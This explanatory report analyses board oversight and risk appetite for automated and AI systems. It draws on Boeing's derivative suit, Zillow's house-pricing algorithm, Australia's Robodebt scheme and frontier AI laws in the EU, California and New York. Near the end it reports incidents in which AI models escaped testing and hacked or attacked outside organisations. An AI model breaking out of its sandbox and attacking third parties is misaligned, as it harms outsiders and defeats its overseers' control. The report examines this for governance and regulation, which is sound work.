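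The ruling does not establish that a safety committee would have prevented the crashes. Directors are rarely software engineers, and managers could have given the committee the same reassurances they gave the board. A committee would have had a better chance of preventing the second crash after the Lion Air crash, when its members could have asked why one sensor was enough and whether the plane should keep flying.

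### A settlement that the directors' insurers paid

The case settled before trial. In November 2021 the two sides proposed that Boeing recover $237.5 million from the directors' insurers. The Fire & Police Pension Association of Colorado's *Statements on Proposed Settlement of Boeing Lawsuit* (2021) described this as the largest monetary recovery for a claim of this type in Delaware's courts. A judge approved the settlement in February 2022, according to AP's *Judge OKs Boeing Settlement with Investors Over 737 Max* (2022).

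Boeing also agreed to change how it was run. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by one of the funds' law firms, lists the main terms:

- add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three directors with relevant safety knowledge;
- write into the company's bylaws that different people must serve as chief executive and chair of the board;
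- run a five-year programme in which employees can take safety concerns to an ombudsperson, who reports to the chief aerospace safety officer.

These terms address the missing expertise and the blocked complaints. But the ombudsperson reports to an executive, so employees' warnings still pass through management before they reach the board. The reforms also did not end Boeing's safety problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 mid-flight.

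The settlement was a weak penalty for individual directors because their insurers paid. The money went to Boeing, not to the families of the dead, who had to bring their own claims. A derivative suit compensates the company for the losses its directors caused it, which may be much smaller than the harm they allowed it to do to other people.

### The same test for a company that depends on AI

Suppose a Delaware company sells only an AI model that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to inject. Like Blue Bell, it has a single regulated product that can kill its customers, so a court would very probably treat dosing errors as mission critical.

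| | Missing at Boeing | What the insulin company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Direct responsibility for airplane safety | Make one board committee responsible for dosing errors |
| Agenda | Regular discussion of safety | Discuss dosing errors every quarter, separately from sales |
| Reporting line | A duty on management to report safety problems | Require the head of safety to send the committee the error figures, good or bad |
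| Warnings | A way for employees' complaints to reach directors | Let staff contact the committee directly, and report serious injuries to it within two days |

An AI company is probably most likely to go wrong in what it puts on the board's agenda. Boeing's board spent plenty of time on the 737 MAX, and an AI company's directors may likewise talk about AI at every meeting. They may conclude that they are overseeing it when they have only discussed new features, computing costs and competitors.

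Suppose the company updates its model in March. Reports of dangerously low blood sugar rise from 3 a month to 12, and engineers suspect the update, but the board's papers for May cover only new subscriptions and customer satisfaction. If patients died in June, shareholders could bring much the same claim as in *Marchand*.

If the committee had received the figures and done nothing, shareholders could argue that the directors had ignored a warning. If the committee had instead questioned the engineers, lowered the maximum dose and kept the product on sale because patients without it would make more mistakes, the directors would have made a decision. A court would be unlikely to hold them liable for that decision, even if it proved disastrous.

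The analogy with Boeing is weakest on what counts as a warning. The crash of a new airliner is obvious, and engineers could trace MCAS's actions to its rules. But an AI model may become slightly worse after an update, and the only evidence may be a rise in its error rate from 0.5% to 0.7%. A limit approved by the board in advance, like the one in the invented lender's risk appetite statement, would help directors recognise that rise as a warning.

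A precise limit could also help shareholders to sue. If the minutes record that errors exceeded the limit in three consecutive quarters and nobody acted, the directors will struggle to claim that they saw no warning. A board that intends to respond to breaches is still better off with a precise limit, because the record of its response would be its best defence. A cautious lawyer might prefer to say that the company has a "low appetite" for dosing errors. Such vague wording might help a board that does not intend to respond, which suggests that it should worry shareholders.

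Whether AI is mission critical depends on how a company uses it. A furniture shop that forecasts demand with AI may lose money on unsold sofas, but the forecasts are unlikely to be one of its central legal or safety risks. A bank that uses AI to approve loans is closer to the insulin company, because a faulty model could cause the bank to break laws against lending discrimination.

*Managing AI Risk* (January 2026), the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's advice to boards, warns that directors "may face" Caremark suits if AI causes financial losses, but it does not cite a ruling on such a claim. It recommends that boards approve a framework for AI vendors that defines the company's risk appetite and sets thresholds for approval. Its examples of enforcement are cases that regulators brought against companies, such as the Federal Trade Commission's action accusing the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of failing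 to properly test and monitor another company's AI system.

### Citigroup and the right to make a bad bet

Citigroup's shareholders tried to extend the Caremark duty to business risk. The bank had lost heavily on subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit), and the shareholders argued that its directors had ignored obvious signs of trouble in the housing market. Chancellor Chandler dismissed these claims in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009). He reasoned that Citigroup had systems for monitoring risk, including a board committee that met regularly, and that general bad news about the economy did not prove that the directors had acted in bad faith.

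Chandler thought the shareholders were trying to hold directors liable for "business decisions that, in hindsight, turned out poorly for the Company", as quoted in Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009). The one claim that survived, over the departing chief executive's $68 million severance package, concerned waste rather than oversight. Perkins Coie's *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009) summarises the ruling as a refusal to hold directors personally liable for failing to predict the future or misjudging a business risk.

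The decision did not entirely rule out claims about business risk. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009), the court acknowledged for the first time that directors have a duty to oversee such risk, but made claims based on that duty even harder to win than ordinary Caremark claims.

A board can therefore adopt a high appetite for AI risk without breaching its legal duties. It could spend most of the company's cash on a model that never works, provided the directors informed themselves and honestly believed the project was worthwhile. Disappointing AI projects are common. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) cites a survey of chief executives in which 56% said that AI had brought their companies neither higher revenue nor lower costs.

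Directors cannot, however, choose to break the law because it is profitable. The hypothetical lender's limit of 1,000 wrongful refusals a year applies to breaches of its own lending rules, which are a business standard. Its board could not decide to refuse 1,000 applicants because of their race, which would be illegal. But it could lawfully use a model knowing that some violations might occur despite serious efforts to prevent them. Allen accepted that no reporting system can prevent every violation.

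Directors who take risks in good faith need some protection, because judges who already know the outcome tend to think the risk was obvious. The case for protection is weaker when people other than shareholders bear the loss. Citigroup's shareholders had chosen to invest in a bank and could have sold their shares. Someone injured by an AI product may have no say in who sits on the board, and Delaware's duty of oversight does not give that person a claim. The duty also lets directors decide how many injuries are acceptable, within any limits set by safety law.

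### What company disclosures and surveys reveal

Few large companies have a board committee specifically for technology. PwC reported in August 2026, using data from ESGAUGE, that 17% of S&P 500 boards had one, up from 15% in 2021. That is an increase of about ten boards.

A company without a technology committee may still oversee AI properly. PwC suggests that the full board should usually handle AI strategy, while the audit committee oversees AI risk and model governance. But audit committees already have many other duties. Boeing's was responsible for risk in general and did not examine the most important risk, airplane safety.

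In PwC's 2026 survey of corporate directors, which it had not yet published in full, 71% named AI as the board capability most in need of strengthening. The figure measures directors' opinions of their boards, not the boards' performance, and may also reflect the current attention to AI. Petro reports that research by the National Association of Corporate Directors found boards discussing AI much more often, but with a "notable gap" in established governance frameworks.

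None of these figures shows how many boards have set a limit on AI risk. A count of written AI policies would not show this either, because a policy can contain only promises to be responsible. Boards are also under pressure to accept more risk. PwC found that S&P 500 companies that spent more than 0.5% of their revenue on AI beat the typical shareholder return in their sector by 21% between 2022 and 2025, while those that spent less fell 2% short. The comparison excludes companies that build AI, such as Microsoft. It does not prove that AI spending caused the higher returns, because successful companies can afford to spend more.

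An outsider judging whether a board really oversees its AI would need to know which reports reached the directors, what the directors asked and whether they ever restricted a system. Minutes and board papers may contain the answers, and in Delaware shareholders with a proper purpose can request them. After the Boeing ruling, Weil Gotshal (2021) advised directors to document their oversight of safety with such requests in mind. Since March 2025, an amendment to Delaware's law has largely limited these requests to formal records, so shareholders are less likely to see any emails in which directors or managers contradict the official account.

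## Zillow and Robodebt: two decisions to stop an automated system

Lawsuits and a public inquiry have revealed much about how two organisations decided whether to stop an automated system. Zillow, an American property website, bought and resold houses using an algorithm's price forecasts. It began to worry about the forecasts in the spring of 2021 and closed the house-buying business that November. The Australian government used a formula to claim money back from people on benefits, in a scheme known as Robodebt. Government lawyers questioned the formula in December 2014, but the government kept relying on it until November 2019.

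### Zillow's bet on house prices

Zillow Offers, which opened in 2018, bought houses for cash, renovated them and resold them. To avoid losing money, Zillow had to forecast what a house would sell for three to six months later. It based its offers on an algorithm and the judgement of pricing analysts.

*What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, describes a tense meeting of executives and managers about the company buying too few houses. It took place in the spring of 2021, around the time the company started to worry about the algorithm's accuracy. The business was earning more than expected, but it was going to miss its annual target for buying houses and had fallen behind its main competitor, Opendoor. A senior vice president called this "code red", according to someone who attended.

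Zillow responded with Project Ketchup, a plan to catch up. *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises investors' later allegations that managers added "overlays" of as much as 7% to the algorithm's prices. The investors also alleged that Zillow cut the work it ordered on each house and the rates it paid, so many contractors took on fewer jobs or none, and houses waiting for renovation piled up. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter. In August, Zillow attributed the growth to better pricing models and strong demand.

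In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). An employee in southern California told Business Insider that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, although executives wanted 50% to 60%, and that "no one pumped the brakes" (quoted in Inman, 2021). Zillow Group's *Reported Consolidated Results* show that inventory, which was mostly houses, rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion in September 2021, or from about 10% of the company's current assets to 48%.

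On 18 October, Zillow paused new purchases and blamed a shortage of labour and supplies. On 2 November, it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce, roughly 2,000 jobs. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had yet to buy (Zillow Group, 2021). It had already signed contracts for many of these, so deciding to close the business did not end the losses immediately.

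Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated" and that expanding the business would make the company's earnings and balance sheet too volatile. On the investor call, Zillow described a swing from a gain of 5.76% to a loss of between 5% and 7%. Barton was in effect stating a risk appetite, since the algorithm's errors had become larger than the company was willing to accept. But he stated it after the losses, and the Basel Committee wants banks to set theirs in advance.

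### Whether the algorithm was to blame

The overlays complicate Barton's explanation. Suppose the algorithm valued a house at $400,000, and Zillow could resell it for exactly that. With a 7% overlay, Zillow would pay $428,000 and lose $28,000, or 6.5% of the purchase price, before counting fees and renovation. Even a perfect forecast would therefore have produced a loss in the range that Zillow reported. *Brief in Opposition* (Melanson, Kathrein and colleagues, 2026), written for the investors, emphasizes that the error rate Zillow admitted was about as large as its biggest overlays.

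The resemblance does not show that the algorithm worked. The 7% was a maximum, and Zillow had publicly acknowledged in May 2021 that its pricing needed to be more accurate. The low offers of early 2021 were probably forecasting errors too, although they produced unexpectedly high profits and nobody seems to have treated them as a danger. To separate the algorithm's errors from the effect of the overlays, Zillow could compare each resale price with the algorithm's original figure and with the amount it paid. If the original figures were close to the resale prices, the overlays caused most of the loss.

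More owners may accept offers because the algorithm has become better at matching the market or because the company is paying too much. Once managers had used the overlays to raise prices across the system, Zillow could no longer tell from the acceptance rate which was happening.

According to the investors' account, people at Zillow made the algorithm's offers riskier, although human adjustments are usually supposed to make them safer. They added up to 7% to thousands of offers to meet a target that senior management cared about. Together, these increases changed how much the company could lose if the market slowed, which is a decision for whoever sets the risk appetite.

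Zillow denies misleading anyone. It argued that it had claimed only "progress" on its pricing models and that the press and analysts had already reported its difficulties (Real Estate News, 2026). In October 2026 it agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the investors' suit, three weeks after the US Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal over the case's class status (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). The settlement needs a judge's approval and includes no admission of wrongdoing. *Zillow $212.5M Investor Settlement Over Zillow Offers* (Levine, 2026) reported that insurers would cover about $48 million, leaving Zillow to pay some $164 million. The settlement does not establish what the board knew about the overlays, and separate suits against officers and directors were still pending.

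### How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt was rule-based automation and did not involve machine learning. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office supplied income figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain. People who did not reply or could not find old payslips could be billed based on the average.

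The formula is reliable only for people with steady earnings. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while on benefits. The annual total is A$13,000, so the formula assumes earnings of A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the student would appear to owe A$200 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in total, despite owing nothing.

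Before the scheme, staff usually investigated such mismatches, for example by asking employers for pay records. Robodebt removed most of that work and left recipients to disprove the debt. In Baum and Laux's terms, the department took away the gate and left recipients with a switch.

### Five years of warnings

The government announced the scheme in its May 2015 budget as a way to save money. By then its lawyers had already raised the central problem, and others raised it again several times:

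| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Officials continued to develop the scheme |
| February 2015 | A briefing told Scott Morrison, then social services minister, that the plan would need new legislation | The proposal that Morrison took to cabinet omitted this |
| Early 2017 | Recipients, journalists and community groups reported false debts | The government changed the letters and the website but kept averaging |
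| From March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department did not appeal, so no court considered the question |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was unlawful | The Department of Social Services left the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion | In November the government stopped raising debts by averaging alone |

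Later that November, the Federal Court, with the government's agreement, declared one such debt unlawful. Morrison, who had become prime minister in 2018, apologised in June 2020.

A new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. In its *Report* (2023), Holmes described how little interest officials had shown in whether the scheme was legal, and how far they went to oblige ministers who wanted savings. She also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

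The legal departments did not restrain the scheme. Neilson (2023), in *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, reports that in September 2017 lawyers at the Department of Social Services sought advice to justify averaging when others were already questioning whether it was lawful. Advisers asked to find support for a decision tend to look for it, and everyone involved could tell from the request which answer the department wanted.

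Holmes found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared from the proposal. Morrison rejected the finding. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, had done nothing of substance when she encountered information about the scheme's illegality, and that Alan Tudge, the human services minister, had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

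The government's best opportunity to stop the scheme came in early 2017, when, according to Holmes, its "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent". The Australian Government's response cited figures of 220,439 reviews in the phase before 2017 and 928,751 in the later phases, so the department carried out about four-fifths of the reviews after the problems were clear. Not every review led to a debt, so the figures give only a rough sense of the harm caused by the delay.

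When the Federal Court approved a settlement of the Robodebt class action in June 2021, the judge put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after evidence from the royal commission led to a second round of litigation.

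In a statement titled *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Prime Minister of Australia, a political opponent of the ministers responsible, counted more than 500,000 victims. Totals like this don't measure the distress the debts caused. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

Individuals faced consequences even later. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell and her successor Renée Leon, had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It could not penalise those who had already left. In February 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had earlier declined to act, decided to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it.

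### Errors that looked like losses and errors that looked like savings

When Zillow overpaid for a house, the seller kept the extra money and Zillow took the loss. Within a few months, Zillow had to sell the house or write down its value, and its accountants reported the result to the chief executive and the market. Closing the business hurt employees and contractors, but most of the people whose houses Zillow had mispriced benefited.

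By contrast, if the student in the example paid the false debt of A$2,600, the department recorded it as money recovered, which was what ministers had asked for. The more often the formula was wrong in the government's favour, the more successful the scheme appeared. The scheme eventually cost the government a large sum, but taxpayers paid it years later, often after the responsible people had changed jobs.

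This difference probably explains much of why Zillow took seven or eight months and Australia took five years. It also suggests that when a system mainly harms other people, the organisation running it can record the errors in its own accounts. Suppose the department had claimed A$100 million in debts, checked a random 1,000 of them against payslips and found 400 false. If false debts were about the same size as real ones, it could have cut its reported savings to A$60 million that year. Ministers would then have seen the errors in a figure they already followed.

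### Limits on error

Zillow had numbers that could have served as limits, but only if someone had been required to act on a breach. If the employee's account is right, one was the desired acceptance rate of 50% to 60%, which Zillow exceeded without slowing down.

A limit on forecasting error would also have been slow to take effect. Zillow learned how accurate a forecast was when it sold the house, and during the third quarter it bought more than three houses for each one it sold. By the time the errors appeared in its results, it owned thousands more houses priced in the same way. A cap on the number of unsold houses would have limited the risk sooner, just as the hourly cap on refunds protected the hypothetical Singapore bank before anyone could count its agent's mistakes.

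Robodebt had a savings target, but the government set no limit on false debts that would stop the scheme. Such a limit would have been easy to design, because payslips can show whether a debt is real. Re-checking even a few hundred files in 2016 would have revealed a serious problem.

A limit on false debts would not have solved the main problem, because no risk appetite can justify an unlawful method. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes the findings that the scheme was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act. Even if averaging had been wrong only 1% of the time, the department would have needed a legal basis for raising debts that way.

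### Who heard the warnings and who could act on them

Bad news reached Zillow's leaders partly through sources that did not depend on staff to report it. Staff may have kept quiet about overpaying while the company was trying to meet its target, but the unsold houses still appeared in the quarterly accounts. By the end of October, outside analysts had also published comparisons of Zillow's asking prices with what it had paid.

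Robodebt's managers received more explicit warnings, several from people whose job was to give them. Those warnings depended on officials to pass them on. IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), a summary for public servants, describes an over-compliant public service that tried to give ministers what they wanted. An official who believed the minister was relying on the savings for the budget had a reason to leave legal advice in draft. Directors of a Delaware company can be sued for ignoring a warning, as Boeing's were, but the people who received these warnings faced no comparable threat at the time.

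Zillow's leaders could close Zillow Offers, its house-buying business, without persuading anyone outside the company, and they had a profitable business to fall back on. Zillow's advertising and software segment earned $130 million before tax in the quarter when the house-buying segment lost $422 million, and Barton pointed out that Zillow Offers served only a small portion of customers. A company whose only product is the faulty system would find it harder to stop.

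Australia's ministers were just as free to stop the formula at any time, but when they did not, nobody else could easily force them to. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme examined the lawyers, the tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that might have ended the scheme but "did not or could not". The tribunal could set aside one person's debt, but this did not change the rule for everyone else. The Ombudsman could investigate and make recommendations, but the two departments misled it.

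A court could rule on whether averaging was lawful only if a recipient sued and the case reached judgment. In 2019 the government wiped the debt of Madeleine Masterton, the first person to bring a test case, before the court had ruled. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, obtained the ruling that November. An organisation that can settle each complaint separately may be able to keep the underlying system running for years.

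The government stopped Robodebt within about two months of the Solicitor-General's opinion. It could have asked for one in 2014, when its own lawyers first raised doubts. A rule requiring officials to get an independent legal opinion before launching a scheme of disputed legality, and to publish it or at least send it to cabinet, would have made the warning much harder to overlook. Ministers could still have ignored the advice, but they would have had to do so knowingly.

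### What two cases chosen with hindsight can show

Both cases are famous failures, and knowing how they ended makes it easy to find a pattern in them. Zillow was a company that had to predict a market, while Robodebt was run by a government that had to obey a statute. Either difference could help explain why Zillow stopped sooner, but two cases are too few to separate their effects.

Other cases also fit the pattern badly. An organisation that bears its own losses does not always stop in time. Citigroup bore its own losses on subprime mortgages and still lost heavily. Stopping quickly is not always wise either. Zillow's competitors continued to buy houses after Zillow stopped. One of them, Opendoor, lost almost $1.4 billion in 2022, which makes Zillow's decision look good, but in November 2021 nobody could be sure that it was right to leave.

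A single case can disprove a general claim, even if it was chosen because it went badly. Zillow's overlays, if the investors describe them correctly, show that human adjustment can add to an automated system's risk. Robodebt shows that a large organisation can employ lawyers, receive their warnings and still run an unlawful system.

Dated documents also make criticism of Robodebt less dependent on hindsight. The legal advice of December 2014 preceded the scheme, and the complaints of early 2017 preceded four-fifths of the reviews. Critics can therefore argue that officials should have dealt with the advice and complaints they already had, without claiming that they should have foreseen the outcome. The evidence on Zillow is weaker in this respect, because much of the information about what managers knew comes from anonymous employees and people suing the company.

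These two cases cannot show how often leaders ignore warnings or withdraw a system they should have kept. To estimate these rates, researchers would have to choose a group of automated systems at launch and follow all of them, including those that managers quietly corrected after a month and those that never caused trouble.

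## Laws that make frontier AI developers state what risk is acceptable

Robodebt ran for years partly because the losses from its errors fell on people other than those running it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can also impose losses on outsiders, and on a much larger scale. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals or make a biological weapon, few of the victims would be the developer's customers or shareholders.

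Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $2 billion a year, with a 1% chance each year of a disaster that costs society $500 billion. Society's expected loss is $5 billion a year. But if the company is worth $100 billion, its shareholders can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is only $1 billion a year. The release is a good bet for them, although it would benefit society only if the model's users gained at least another $3 billion a year. This problem exists whenever a disaster could cost more than the company is worth.

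A company's risk capacity is the loss it can absorb before going bankrupt, but the harm it causes others can be far greater than that. Its board could therefore set a risk appetite well within its capacity, enforce it strictly and still expose the public to too much risk. Competition makes this more likely because a developer that delays a release may lose customers to rivals.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators should in principle set the acceptable level of risk through a democratic process. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. Lawmakers have not set a comparable number for AI. Instead, the European Union, California and New York make developers write down how they decide what risk is acceptable, and can penalise some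 developers for breaking their own rules.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems such as credit scoring. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most advanced. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks these models pose to society.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. The Code is voluntary, and companies can comply with the Act by other means. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the Act (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues,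 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

Every signatory to the EU Code of Practice must manage four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation (*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI). For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. A cyberattack tier might begin when a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help.

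The company then describes the safeguards that each tier requires and explains why they would keep the risk acceptable. It also has to include a safety margin, because testers may have failed to bring out the model's full abilities, the model may improve after the test, or users may find a way around the safeguards.

If the company does not find the risks acceptable under its own criteria, it may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. It must take the necessary steps, such as withholding the model, restricting access or recalling it, and then strengthen the safeguards and repeat the assessment. The same applies if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

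The Code leaves companies to set the level of acceptable risk. They choose their own tiers, and the Code allows them to estimate a risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". A company can also revise its criteria if it explains the change in a changelog and its framework remains "state-of-the-art". A developer whose model had just reached an inconvenient tier could therefore try to redefine that tier. It would have to send the revised framework to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, within five business days of approving it.

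The AI Office also receives a report on each model. The report must explain in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and what would make the explanation invalid. The last item works like the record of assumptions in a bank's risk appetite statement. If a company writes that its explanation assumes nobody will steal the model, a theft should force it to reconsider.

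The Code is more specific about who is responsible. A company meets its requirements on responsibility if, as appropriate to its risks, it makes these arrangements:

- a board committee, or a suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk;
- the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks that their work creates;
- at least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer, monitors and supports that work;
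- internal audit, or someone in a similar role, tells the board whether the company's processes are adequate.

These are the three lines, with a board above them. Three years earlier, Schuett had found no evidence that AI laboratories used the three lines. The company's management bodies must also check whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. But the Code does not give the board committee a veto over releases, so a company could meet this part of the Code with a committee that only reviews decisions its executives have already made.

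### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first US state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

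| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Main duties apply to | Models with systemic risk | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Who sets the acceptable risk | The company, which must justify it | The company | The company |
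| If the company's criteria are not met | It may not proceed, if it has signed the Code | It must follow its published framework | It must follow its published framework |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be, so a company could accept a 1% chance a year or a 10% chance, or not give a figure.

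SB 53 requires less of senior management than the Code does. A company's framework must describe the internal governance that ensures staff follow it, but the company decides who may accept a risk. The law does require large developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting safety concerns. Developers must share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, which is similar to the reporting line that Boeing's board lacked.

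The law firm Cooley notes that New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 in many respects but adds provisions on incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and regulatory oversight. Large developers must implement, publish and follow a framework, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. They will have 72 hours to report a qualifying safety incident, and the state's attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, but private individuals cannot (Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

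New York could eventually go further than California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad powers for the state's Department of Financial Services to make and enforce rules. The department also supervises banks, so it knows how to question a board about its risk appetite. It is unclear whether the department could use these powers to set a maximum level of risk.

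The state fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but only $1 million per violation in California. New York's original law would have allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final version cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company might lose more than $1 million by delaying a popular model by a day, so the state penalties probably matter mainly because a public finding of wrongdoing would damage its reputation.

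Like the threat of a shareholder suit, a law that holds companies to their own promises can discourage them from making precise ones. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and had not done so. OpenAI would have been less exposed to this complaint if it had promised less. The Code reduces this problem by requiring measurable tiers, so a signatory cannot just promise to be careful.

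### The first test of the laws

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, probably because the law makes losing control of a model a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The EU's Code has a broader reporting duty. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved,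 whether or not anyone was hurt.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

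The Commission has used its powers cautiously so far. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, then asked for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. By early December it was officially still assessing the companies' replies, but was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

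The companies may have a good legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The Code covers development as well as release, but it only describes how to comply with the Act and cannot add duties to it. If the exemption applies, the EU can regulate a dangerous model once it is on sale but may have much less power over the same model during testing.

The Commission also relies heavily on what companies tell it. Three civil society groups pointed out in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to check companies' test results and use of computing power for itself.

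### Turning a risk tolerance into paired thresholds

A regulator that wanted to set a maximum risk would need to connect it to something developers can measure. Campos and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research group SaferAI, propose a way to do this. It starts with a risk tolerance, which they define as the total level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI. They prefer to state it as a probability and a severity per year.

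Experts then build a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the harm could happen, with an estimate for each step. The risk model produces pairs of thresholds, one for a key risk indicator, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, and one for a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If an AI model reaches the first threshold, its safeguards must reach the second.

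In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must have a certain level of protection against theft to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They do not show the calculation, but for safeguards against misuse it might work as follows, using invented estimates.

Suppose criminals try to use the model in 20 major attacks a year. With a score of 60%, it could complete the hardest step in a quarter of them, and one in 50 of those would cause at least $500 million in damage. Without safeguards, the expected number of disasters is 20 × 0.25 × 0.02, or 0.1 a year. To reduce that to 0.01, which is about a 1% chance a year, the safeguards must stop nine in ten attempts.

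| Score on the hacking test | Chance of completing the hardest step | Expected disasters a year without safeguards | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 12.5% | 0.05 | 80% |
| 60% | 25% | 0.10 | 90% |
| 80% | 50% | 0.20 | 95% |

A company that knows two of the three quantities (tolerance, capability and safeguards) can work out the third. If its best safeguards stop only 80% of attempts, it can safely develop a model that scores 45% but not one that scores 60%. For the 60% model, Campos and colleagues would require the company to pause development until its safeguards improve.

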